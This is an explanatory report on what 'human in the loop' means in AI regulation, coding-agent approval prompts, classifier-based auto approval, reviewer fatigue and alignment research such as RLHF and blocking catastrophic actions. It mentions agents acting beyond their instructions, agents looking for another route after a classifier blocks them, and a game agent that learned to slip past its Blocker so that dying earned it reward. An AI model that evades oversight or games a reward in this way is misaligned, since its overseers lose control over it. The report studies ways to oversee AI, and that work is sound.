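| Term | European expert group, 2019 | Singapore, 2020 |
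|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | No decision takes effect until a person acts |
| On the loop | A person can intervene in the design cycle and monitors operation | Another name for "over the loop" |
| Over the loop | Not defined | A person supervises, and can take control or adjust settings while the system runs |
| Out of the loop | Not defined | No person oversees or can override the execution of decisions |
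| In command | People decide when and how to use the system | Not defined |

Singapore's definitions are closer to the military ones and much easier to apply, but its term "over the loop" can confuse readers who know it from elsewhere. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, uses the term for an operator with strategic oversight but no detailed control, who may be less able to intervene than someone on the loop.

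PDPC's illustration of "over the loop" fits its definition poorly. A satellite navigation system offers a driver several routes, and she can change the settings on the way if she meets a traffic jam. But she chooses the route and drives the car herself, so nothing happens until she acts. This is level 2 or 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and both levels are in the loop. A car that drove itself along a route while she watched, ready to take the wheel, would be a better example.

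### Choosing a term by the risk of harm

PDPC advises organisations to choose among the three arrangements with a four-cell matrix that plots the probability that a decision harms someone against the severity of that harm. An organisation first defines the harm, then estimates both, and uses the result to decide how closely people should be involved.

PDPC works through one example, an online shop that wants AI to recommend food products. The harm it considers is a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer's needs. The severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability depends on how good the software is, but whether the probability is high or low, the shop can leave humans out of the loop as long as it reviews that choice regularly.

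The customer in this example still makes a decision, since nothing reaches her basket until she puts it there. "Out of the loop" describes the shop's staff, who don't check the recommendations. The result also depends on how the shop defines harm. If a customer has told the shop about a peanut allergy and the software recommends a snack containing peanuts, she may assume that it took her allergy into account. The shop would then have to consider a possible medical emergency, which might put the same software in a different cell.

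A medical diagnosis is harder to place in the matrix. PDPC illustrates "in the loop" with a doctor who uses software to suggest possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision. PDPC doesn't place this example in the matrix, but a hospital could. The harm is a wrong treatment or no treatment, which is severe if the illness is serious. The probability of harm depends on how often the software is wrong. Better software lowers that probability and moves the case to the low-probability, high-severity cell, but a missed cancer is still just as serious.

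PDPC doesn't prescribe an answer for either of these cells, but it suggests that organisations also consider whether the harm is physical, whether they can reverse it, and whether a person can practically take part. A doctor usually has at least a few minutes to consider a diagnosis, and some mistaken treatments do lasting damage, so an approval step is feasible and worthwhile. To make an informed decision, the doctor also needs to know which factors the software used and how much weight it gave them.

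A calculation of expected loss can't replace the matrix. Suppose one error costs a customer $2 and happens once in 10 decisions, while another costs $20,000 and happens once in 100,000. The expected loss is 20 cents per decision in both cases, yet the errors sit in opposite corners of the matrix. A company might be content to refund the $2 errors but want a person to watch for the $20,000 errors. However, a reviewer could work for years without seeing one, and attention tends to lapse when errors are that rare.

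Practicality can also outweigh the severity of harm in deciding whether a person should approve a system's decisions. PDPC accepts that approval would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, even though a driverless vehicle can kill. As with the Phalanx gun, these tasks happen too fast for an approval step. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, or that the system be able to shut down safely.

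Grab, a Singaporean company that runs a ride-hailing app, left humans out of the loop mainly because of the number of decisions involved. It told PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need over 830 people checking at any moment. Another reason was that a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone.

Suade Labs, which makes software for complying with financial regulation, applied two of the framework's terms to one product. It kept a human in the loop for interpreting results, because this takes expert knowledge and mistakes are expensive. It described its approach to tuning as "over the loop", because some customers would rather have false alarms than miss cases, while others would rather miss a few. Such tuning looks more like configuring a product than supervising it. According to Computer Weekly, DBS Bank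 considered the matrix and chose "over the loop" for checks against money laundering, which allowed the AI model to classify transactions.

Canada's federal government has gone further by tying fixed requirements to levels of impact. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments, sets four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible a decision's effects are. The original version, since amended, included requirements headed "Human-in-the-loop for decisions". They allowed a system to decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but required specific points for human intervention and a final decision by a person at the two higher ones.

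### AI agents and banks

Singapore returned to the subject in 2026 because AI agents don't fit neatly into a matrix of single decisions. An agent may read a hundred files, write to a database and send an email in the course of one task, and each step carries a different risk. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government agency that also acts as PDPC, describes four levels of human involvement. The third column below gives the nearest loop term:

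| Level | The person's part | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | In the loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | In the loop at those steps, on the loop between them |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or acts when something fails | In the loop at those steps; elsewhere it depends on who is watching |
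| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work afterwards | Out of the loop, unless the observer can stop the agent in time |

At the two middle levels, no single term describes the whole system. A company has to decide which steps need approval. IMDA suggests asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as changing sensitive data, making a payment or permanently deleting records. The agent should also stop when it does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases made without asking them.

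The agency has also become more doubtful about human approval. In 2020 PDPC was mainly concerned with whether a person had to act and whether that person had enough information. The 2026 framework warns that "human-in-the-loop" has to change to deal with automation bias, and recommends that organisations audit their reviewers. Reviewers who rarely reject or change what the agent proposes may be approving everything without thought, and very short response times may be a sign of fatigue.

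Low rejection rates are hard to interpret, however. If reviewers never reject a correct action, the rate is

$$\text{rejection rate} = e \times c$$

where *e* is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time, with a reviewer who catches every error, gives a rate of 1%. So does an agent that is wrong 10% of the time with a reviewer who misses nine errors out of ten. An organisation could tell the two apart by planting some errors of its own and counting how many the reviewer finds. Response times are more useful at the extreme, because someone who approves a page of text after two seconds can't have read it.

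IMDA's framework also provides that an agent's action should not go ahead if reviewers can't be reached or the approval system fails. A company could easily lose this protection by programming the agent to continue after a few minutes without an answer.

In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable cost, while the AI model's processing of text made up 20 to 25%. Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. His company sells technology to businesses that build such systems, so it has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but a review that never changes a decision is still expensive. Pan accepts that a bank may need some checkpoints for accountability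 even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk, which apply to every financial institution in Singapore. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that they cover AI agents as well as other forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reported that institutions should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls, including human oversight, a year later. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

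Under the MAS guidelines, the amount of control depends on the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reported that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while decisions on credit and insurance need stricter controls. Banks must also consider how much autonomy they have given a system. Unlike the EU, which divides duties between provider and deployer, MAS holds banks accountable even for AI they buy from others.

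### A label or a duty

X0PA, a company that sells AI agents for hiring, told IMDA that it keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. An inspector could check whether this puts a human in the loop in Singapore's sense by running a test application through the software to see whether a candidate can reach the shortlist without a recruiter's approval. The test would take an afternoon, and two inspectors would probably agree on the result.

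But a recruiter who approves a candidate every nine seconds would pass the same test, because the label shows only that she has to act, not that she has judged anything. Under Article 14, she must be able to understand the ranking, recognise when it is wrong and overrule it, which is closer to what people want from oversight. If an employer in the EU used such a system, an inspector would have to find out what the recruiter knows and how she works.

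*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the software has a stop button and whether the recruiter has attended a training course. This is cheap, but passing would show little more than a label does about whether the oversight works. In an experiment, testers would plant bad rankings among the real ones and count how many the recruiter corrects.

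If only one in every 50 applications has a planted error, so that the recruiter doesn't start looking for them, a test with 100 errors takes 5,000 applications. If she corrects 70 of the errors, her true correction rate could still plausibly lie anywhere between about 61% and 79%. The inspector would then need to decide whether 70% is good enough, and Article 14 gives no figure.

This uncertainty matters more in the EU than it would in Singapore, where the general frameworks are voluntary. A provider that fails to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for a checklist, and regulators will be under pressure to accept one.

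## Coding agents: approval prompts and the move to supervision

Software developers who use AI agents get approval requests far more often than recruiters who check shortlists. A coding agent, which writes and tests software for its user, may ask for approval of dozens or hundreds of actions a day. The companies that make these agents can count how often users approve or refuse. One of them, Anthropic, has also run a large experiment with planted errors, similar to one that an inspector of hiring software might want.

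A coding agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. A surrounding program gives the model tools by treating certain pieces of that text as requests to read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. Suppose a developer asks an agent why an online shop charges sales tax twice. The model drafts a plan and requests a search for the code that calculates tax. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests to edit one file and run the shop's tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the input and the model tries another change. This repeats until the tests pass or the model writes a question for the developer.

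Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His loop is close to the control engineers' one, since the result of each action helps to determine the next. Products place the person at different points around it:

| Arrangement | The person's part | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
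| Prompt before each command | Approves or refuses the command before it runs | In the loop (approval step) |
| List of pre-approved commands | Decides in advance which commands may run without a prompt | In the loop for unlisted commands; for listed ones, on the loop if she is watching, otherwise out |
| Automatic approval with interruption | Watches, and can stop the agent at any moment | On the loop while she watches, otherwise out |
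| Review of the finished change | Accepts or rejects the new code before it joins the shared version | In the loop for the code, though the commands have already run |

One session can contain all of these. The developer with the tax problem reads and approves the agent's plan. Her list lets the agent run the tests without asking, but installing a new software package triggers a prompt, which she approves. She then turns on automatic approval, watches for ten minutes and stops the agent when it starts to rewrite the checkout page. At lunch she leaves it running. In the afternoon a colleague reads the finished change and accepts it. She was in the loop for the plan and the package, on the loop while she watched and out of the loop at lunch. Her colleague's review could keep bad code out of the shop, but it could not have stopped the agent from deleting customer records during lunch.

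A list can also permit much more than its author intended. A rule that lets the agent run Python scripts, for example, allows it to delete a folder by writing a script that does so and running it.

### "Human in the loop" in product documents

The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, recommends that there always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". That ability could be only a veto, but the specification also recommends approval steps, in the form of confirmation prompts "to ensure a human is in the loop". One passage recommends the prompts for operations in general, another only for sensitive ones. All of this is advice, marked "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", and the specification mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools.

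Makers of toolkits for building agents use "human in the loop" for approval steps of varying strictness. OpenAI calls approvals "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls", and its software pauses the agent until someone approves or rejects the call. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop*, programmers set whether each tool needs approval. If a programmer marks the tool for cancelling orders but forgets the one for issuing refunds, a person reviews only the cancellations. Strands Agents, another toolkit, has a component named HumanInTheLoop that requests approval only for calls that aren't already allowed or trusted.

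OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, recommends a setting called "requireApproval" when a person must approve every call. It recommends "HITL" (human in the loop) when some calls can go ahead without approval, such as payments under $100. OpenRouter therefore uses "human in the loop" for the less strict setting.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic has published detailed usage figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The figures are self-reported and are favourable to automatic approval, which Anthropic sells.

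In February 2026 Anthropic described how users' habits change with experience, based on sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (from when the agent starts working until it stops) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

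That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". When Anthropic used its Claude model to sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These users were steering the work, which isn't quite the same as guarding against harm. Anthropic also accepts that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

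Claude Code can also return control to the user by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its public interface. It estimated that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way" and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified these calls too, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best read as an upper limit. "In the loop" here covers any apparent involvement, which might include just writing the original request.

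Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentages alone can't establish this, because an attentive developer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless.

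Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so many do object when asked about the whole task, though they may have rejected a plan only because it was clumsy. Many users also try to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

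### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether to allow a command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

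Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but the low starting rate is the bigger problem, and fatigue from that session can't explain it. Testers may have learned to click "yes" in earlier jobs, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a test environment that held none of their own work.

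People refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so combining human approval with the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. This is good evidence against hurried approval but much weaker evidence against careful approval, because the experiment had no comparison group of people with more reason to be careful, such as engineers guarding a live customer database.

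Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with classifier approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could account for part of that gap.

### A model as the approver

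On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier takes over most approvals. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and other potentially more damaging actions go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

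The classifier works in two stages: a quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what was flagged. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff, Anthropic found that the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the two stages together also missed more dangerous actions than the quick check alone. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

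In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the record of earlier work. A user who is asked to approve the action can settle the question immediately, because she knows what she meant.

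When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide, so human approval remains as a fallback. For most other actions, the user is on the loop while watching the agent and out of the loop otherwise. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished changes in the morning.

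Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than tired users. In an August 2026 paper, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because working with AI agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

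They first observe that nobody can test an agent in advance on every sequence of actions it might take, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed the tests. Meanwhile she practises less and gradually loses the skill to spot subtle mistakes, the problem Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation".

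The damage could then spread through training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next model will learn to produce more output like that, and its users will have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades within a session, but it can't show what happens to a developer's skill over a year. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' own accounts. The training effect, which they describe as a potential feedback loop, remains a hypothesis.

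Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The developer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows her all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants known errors and checks whether she catches them |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the same kind of work without AI |
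| Workload and scheduling | Colleagues share the reviewing and take enforced breaks |
| Role design | The reviewer has no output target and gains nothing by approving |

Some of these have obvious drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a reviewer's behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever an employer measures. A reviewer who knows her employer times her could leave the page open for longer. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to curb their reliance on AI.

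Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions demands much more of a user than judging search results. They also argue that better tools and explanations would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because neither can fix a tiring job or give a reviewer the necessary skill.

Despite the slogan, they agree with Anthropic that software should handle checks that need no judgment and that people should review related actions together. But they expect attention and skill to keep declining unless employers actively maintain both, so they consider a product with fewer prompts only part of the answer.

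### Six changes to a reviewer's screen

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much a better interface can help human overseers. The study followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they supervised a learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. The assistant was a chatbot, not a coding agent. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. Faas and colleagues class such delayed review as a form of human-on-the-loop oversight, but the students already had their answers by then, so a tutor could not stop a wrong answer and was out of the loop for it.

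After six weeks the tutors found the work tiring and boring, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In week nine the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations by features such as length
- save a conversation for later
- receive feedback on their own comments
- share interesting cases with other tutors
- send a message to a student
- see the assistant behave differently, because the researchers had revised its instructions to reflect the tutors' comments.

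The filter and the sharing page were the most popular. The filter let tutors choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. But the work was still repetitive, and the tutors still doubted that it mattered. The researchers had revised the assistant only once, so most comments had no visible effect.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that he had criticised it for something in one chat and for the opposite in another. An interface can make such disagreements visible, but the teaching staff have to decide how much help the assistant should give.

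The study had eight participants, about three weeks of the new design and no control group, so it can't show how large any benefit was. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A developer who reads an agent's log in the morning has some of the same problems as the tutors, though she can run the code and see at once whether her correction worked.

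### Reviewing the finished change

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument is a good one for programming. The developer with the tax problem might learn more from one finished change than from 150 separate commands, because she can see how the parts fit together and test whether the shop now charges the right amount. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, and that the approach may not work well in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

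Agents also produce more finished work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

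The company reached its target in April 2026. By then AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without a comment stayed at around half.

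Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the problems people would have caught, or perhaps quick human approvals had never caught many. These measures miss service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies' experience may differ.

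Wider surveys differ on how often people review code made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review.

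Reviewers increasingly use AI too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Using AI may also make a reviewer less independent if she learns what a change does from a model similar to the one that wrote it.

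### Approval and review compared

A calculation with invented numbers shows when reviewing outcomes is the better choice. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one request in 2,000 would do serious harm. In 220 working days that makes 44,000 requests, 22 of them harmful. The number that cause lasting damage is

$$L = N h\,(1 - d\,r)$$

where *N* is the number of requests, *h* is the share that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful requests that somebody detects, and *r* is the share of detected ones whose harm is still preventable or reversible. Before a command runs, *r* is 100%.

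| Arrangement | Time per day | *d* | *r* | Lasting harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves every request, 6 seconds each | 20 minutes | 10% | 100% | 20 |
| Developer approves every request, 60 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 60% | 100% | 9 |
| Developer reviews the finished work | 20 minutes | 80% | 50% | 13 |
| Filter flags 10 requests a day, and the developer decides on each in 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 63% | 100% | 8 |
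| Filter blocks the same 10 requests by itself | None | 90% | 100% | 2 |

Reviewing the finished work beats quick approval as long as the developer can still prevent or reverse more than an eighth of the harm she detects. It beats careful approval only if she can prevent or reverse more than three quarters. But careful approval takes over 40% of an eight-hour day, and few people would keep it up for long.

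The argument for reviewing outcomes therefore depends heavily on what the agent can do. A developer can undo a bad edit in a minute, but she can't take back a customer list that the agent has published. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but the share is probably much higher among harmful actions. So it makes sense to let an agent edit code freely but require approval for irreversible actions, as Singapore's framework for agents advises.

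The two filter arrangements differ only in whether the developer reviews flagged requests or the filter blocks them automatically. In both, the filter flags 90% of the harmful requests. When the developer decides, the table assumes that she refuses 70% of the harmful requests flagged and wrongly allows the rest. If she refused only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did at the start of a session, about 19 harmful requests a year would get past her, almost as many as with quick approval. Letting the filter block flagged requests avoids this, but nearly all of the ten requests it stops each day are harmless, and the agent then has to find another way to do work that the developer would have allowed.

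## Alignment writing: humans who train, supervise and direct AI systems

A developer who refuses a coding agent's command stops one action. The people who trained the agent influenced everything it does, though they never saw the command. Alignment writers speak of a "human in the loop" in both cases, and the phrase now also covers the people who direct research at AI companies. Each case has its own loop:

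| Loop | What repeats | The person's part | If the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop | A model produces something, someone judges it, and training adjusts the model | Supplies the judgments | The model stays as it is, or goes on learning from old judgments |
| Action loop | A system acts, observes the result and acts again | Approves or blocks individual actions | Actions wait if they need approval, and otherwise take effect unchecked |
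| Research loop | A company uses its AI models to help build the next ones | Chooses the problems, judges the results and decides whether to continue | The work stops, or AI systems decide what to study and build |

### The training loop

In the simplest training loop, people label examples. Suppose a company wants software that recognises fraudulent emails, and has 100,000 old emails to train it on. At ten seconds each, a clerk would need about seven weeks to label them all. Active learning shortens the job by letting the software choose which examples she sees:

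1. The clerk labels a few hundred emails, and the company trains a model on them.
2. The model estimates how likely each remaining email is to be fraudulent.
3. The software sends her the emails with estimates closest to 50%, because her answers to those will teach the model most.
4. The company retrains the model with the new labels and returns to step 2, until the model is accurate enough.

The method can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the model gives a harmful email a 99% chance of being harmless, the clerk will probably never see it.

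Labels work when each example has a right answer. They are less useful for teaching a robot to do a backflip, which takes a long series of movements. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks better. The program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. But somebody has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard to do for a good backflip.

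Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's opinions. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in a game or simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more reward. A second model, the reward predictor, supplied the reward.
2. Software picked pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person said which clip was better, or that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them.
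3. Training adjusted the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons so far.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward predictor turns its scores into a forecast of what the person will say. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the forecast chance that she prefers clip 1 is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With predicted rewards of 3 and 2, the chance is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since they sometimes slip even when one clip is clearly better, which lowers the chance to about 71%. If she prefers clip 2, training lowers the reward for behaviour like that in clip 1 and raises it for behaviour like that in clip 2.

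The method needed little human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those that learned from the true reward. Seven Atari video games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. In Q*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The people giving feedback were mostly contractors, who needed three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. The backflip took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of five hours' work at $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

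They also tried a form of active learning, training several reward predictors and asking people about the clips for which the predictions differed most. These differences were only a rough guide to which clips were worth asking about, and on some tasks the method did worse than choosing clips at random.

Continuing to ask people for comparisons as the agent changed mattered more. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, one agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

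Christiano and colleagues call the person a "human overseer", but she can't stop the agent. She sees clips of moves it has already made, and it keeps playing when she is away. She is out of the loop for any individual move, but her choices can greatly affect the agent's later behaviour. Companies later trained chatbots in much the same way, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. A contractor who regularly preferred the more confident of two answers may have affected millions of conversations without being able to correct a mistake in any of them.

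### The action loop

A program that learns by trial and error has to make a dangerous mistake at least once before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this by having a person block dangerous actions during training. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, a chase game.

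Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves. For about four and a half hours per game, one of them watched a slowed-down version and saw each move before it took effect. If the move was catastrophic, he substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The paper describes this as having a human "in the loop", but the overseer could only veto moves, so he was on the loop. Machine-learning researchers often use "in the loop" this way. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), for example, also covers a supervisor who watches an agent and overrides it when necessary.

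The researchers meant the human overseer to be temporary, because training an agent can take 100 million steps, too many for anyone to watch. They recorded which moves he blocked and trained an image-recognition model, the Blocker, to imitate his decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples it hadn't trained on, the person moved from on the loop to out of it. In the paper's words, "the human retires", and the Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

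The overseen agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and had no catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't encountered, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues penalised some agents for catastrophes without blocking them. Those agents never stopped causing catastrophes, however large the penalty. In Pong, this was probably because an agent that had mastered the game and hadn't entered the forbidden zone for a while forgot to avoid it and had to learn again. Its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place after the human stopped supervising.

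The results were worse in Road Runner. The agent scored more easily on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first, so it had an incentive to get past the Blocker. After 16 million frames, it found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character chasing it, to kill it. The Blocker, whose training data covered only 20,000 frames, had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position. A person would have seen the Coyote coming, but the human overseer was no longer watching by then.

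The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight, which is a large improvement for a game but would still be too high if the deaths were real.

The human time needed for this kind of oversight is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

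where *t* is the time a person takes over each observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. But *ρ* was low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. An agent that had already learned to avoid it would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days of watching around the clock. Safer agents therefore make this kind of oversight more expensive.

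Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back only when the agent reaches something unfamiliar. In games that can be paused, the software could hold a doubtful action until a person has judged it. That would replace the veto with an approval step for new situations. The difficulty would then shift to detecting those situations, because the software must never miss an unfamiliar danger.

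Roboticists are still automating parts of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most methods for training robots with human help rely on the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. In the paper's system, a second AI agent decides when to step in and supplies the correction, and it keeps learning alongside the robot. A person can still take over in an emergency and so remains on the loop, unlike the 2017 overseer, whose role ended.

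### Work that people can't fully check

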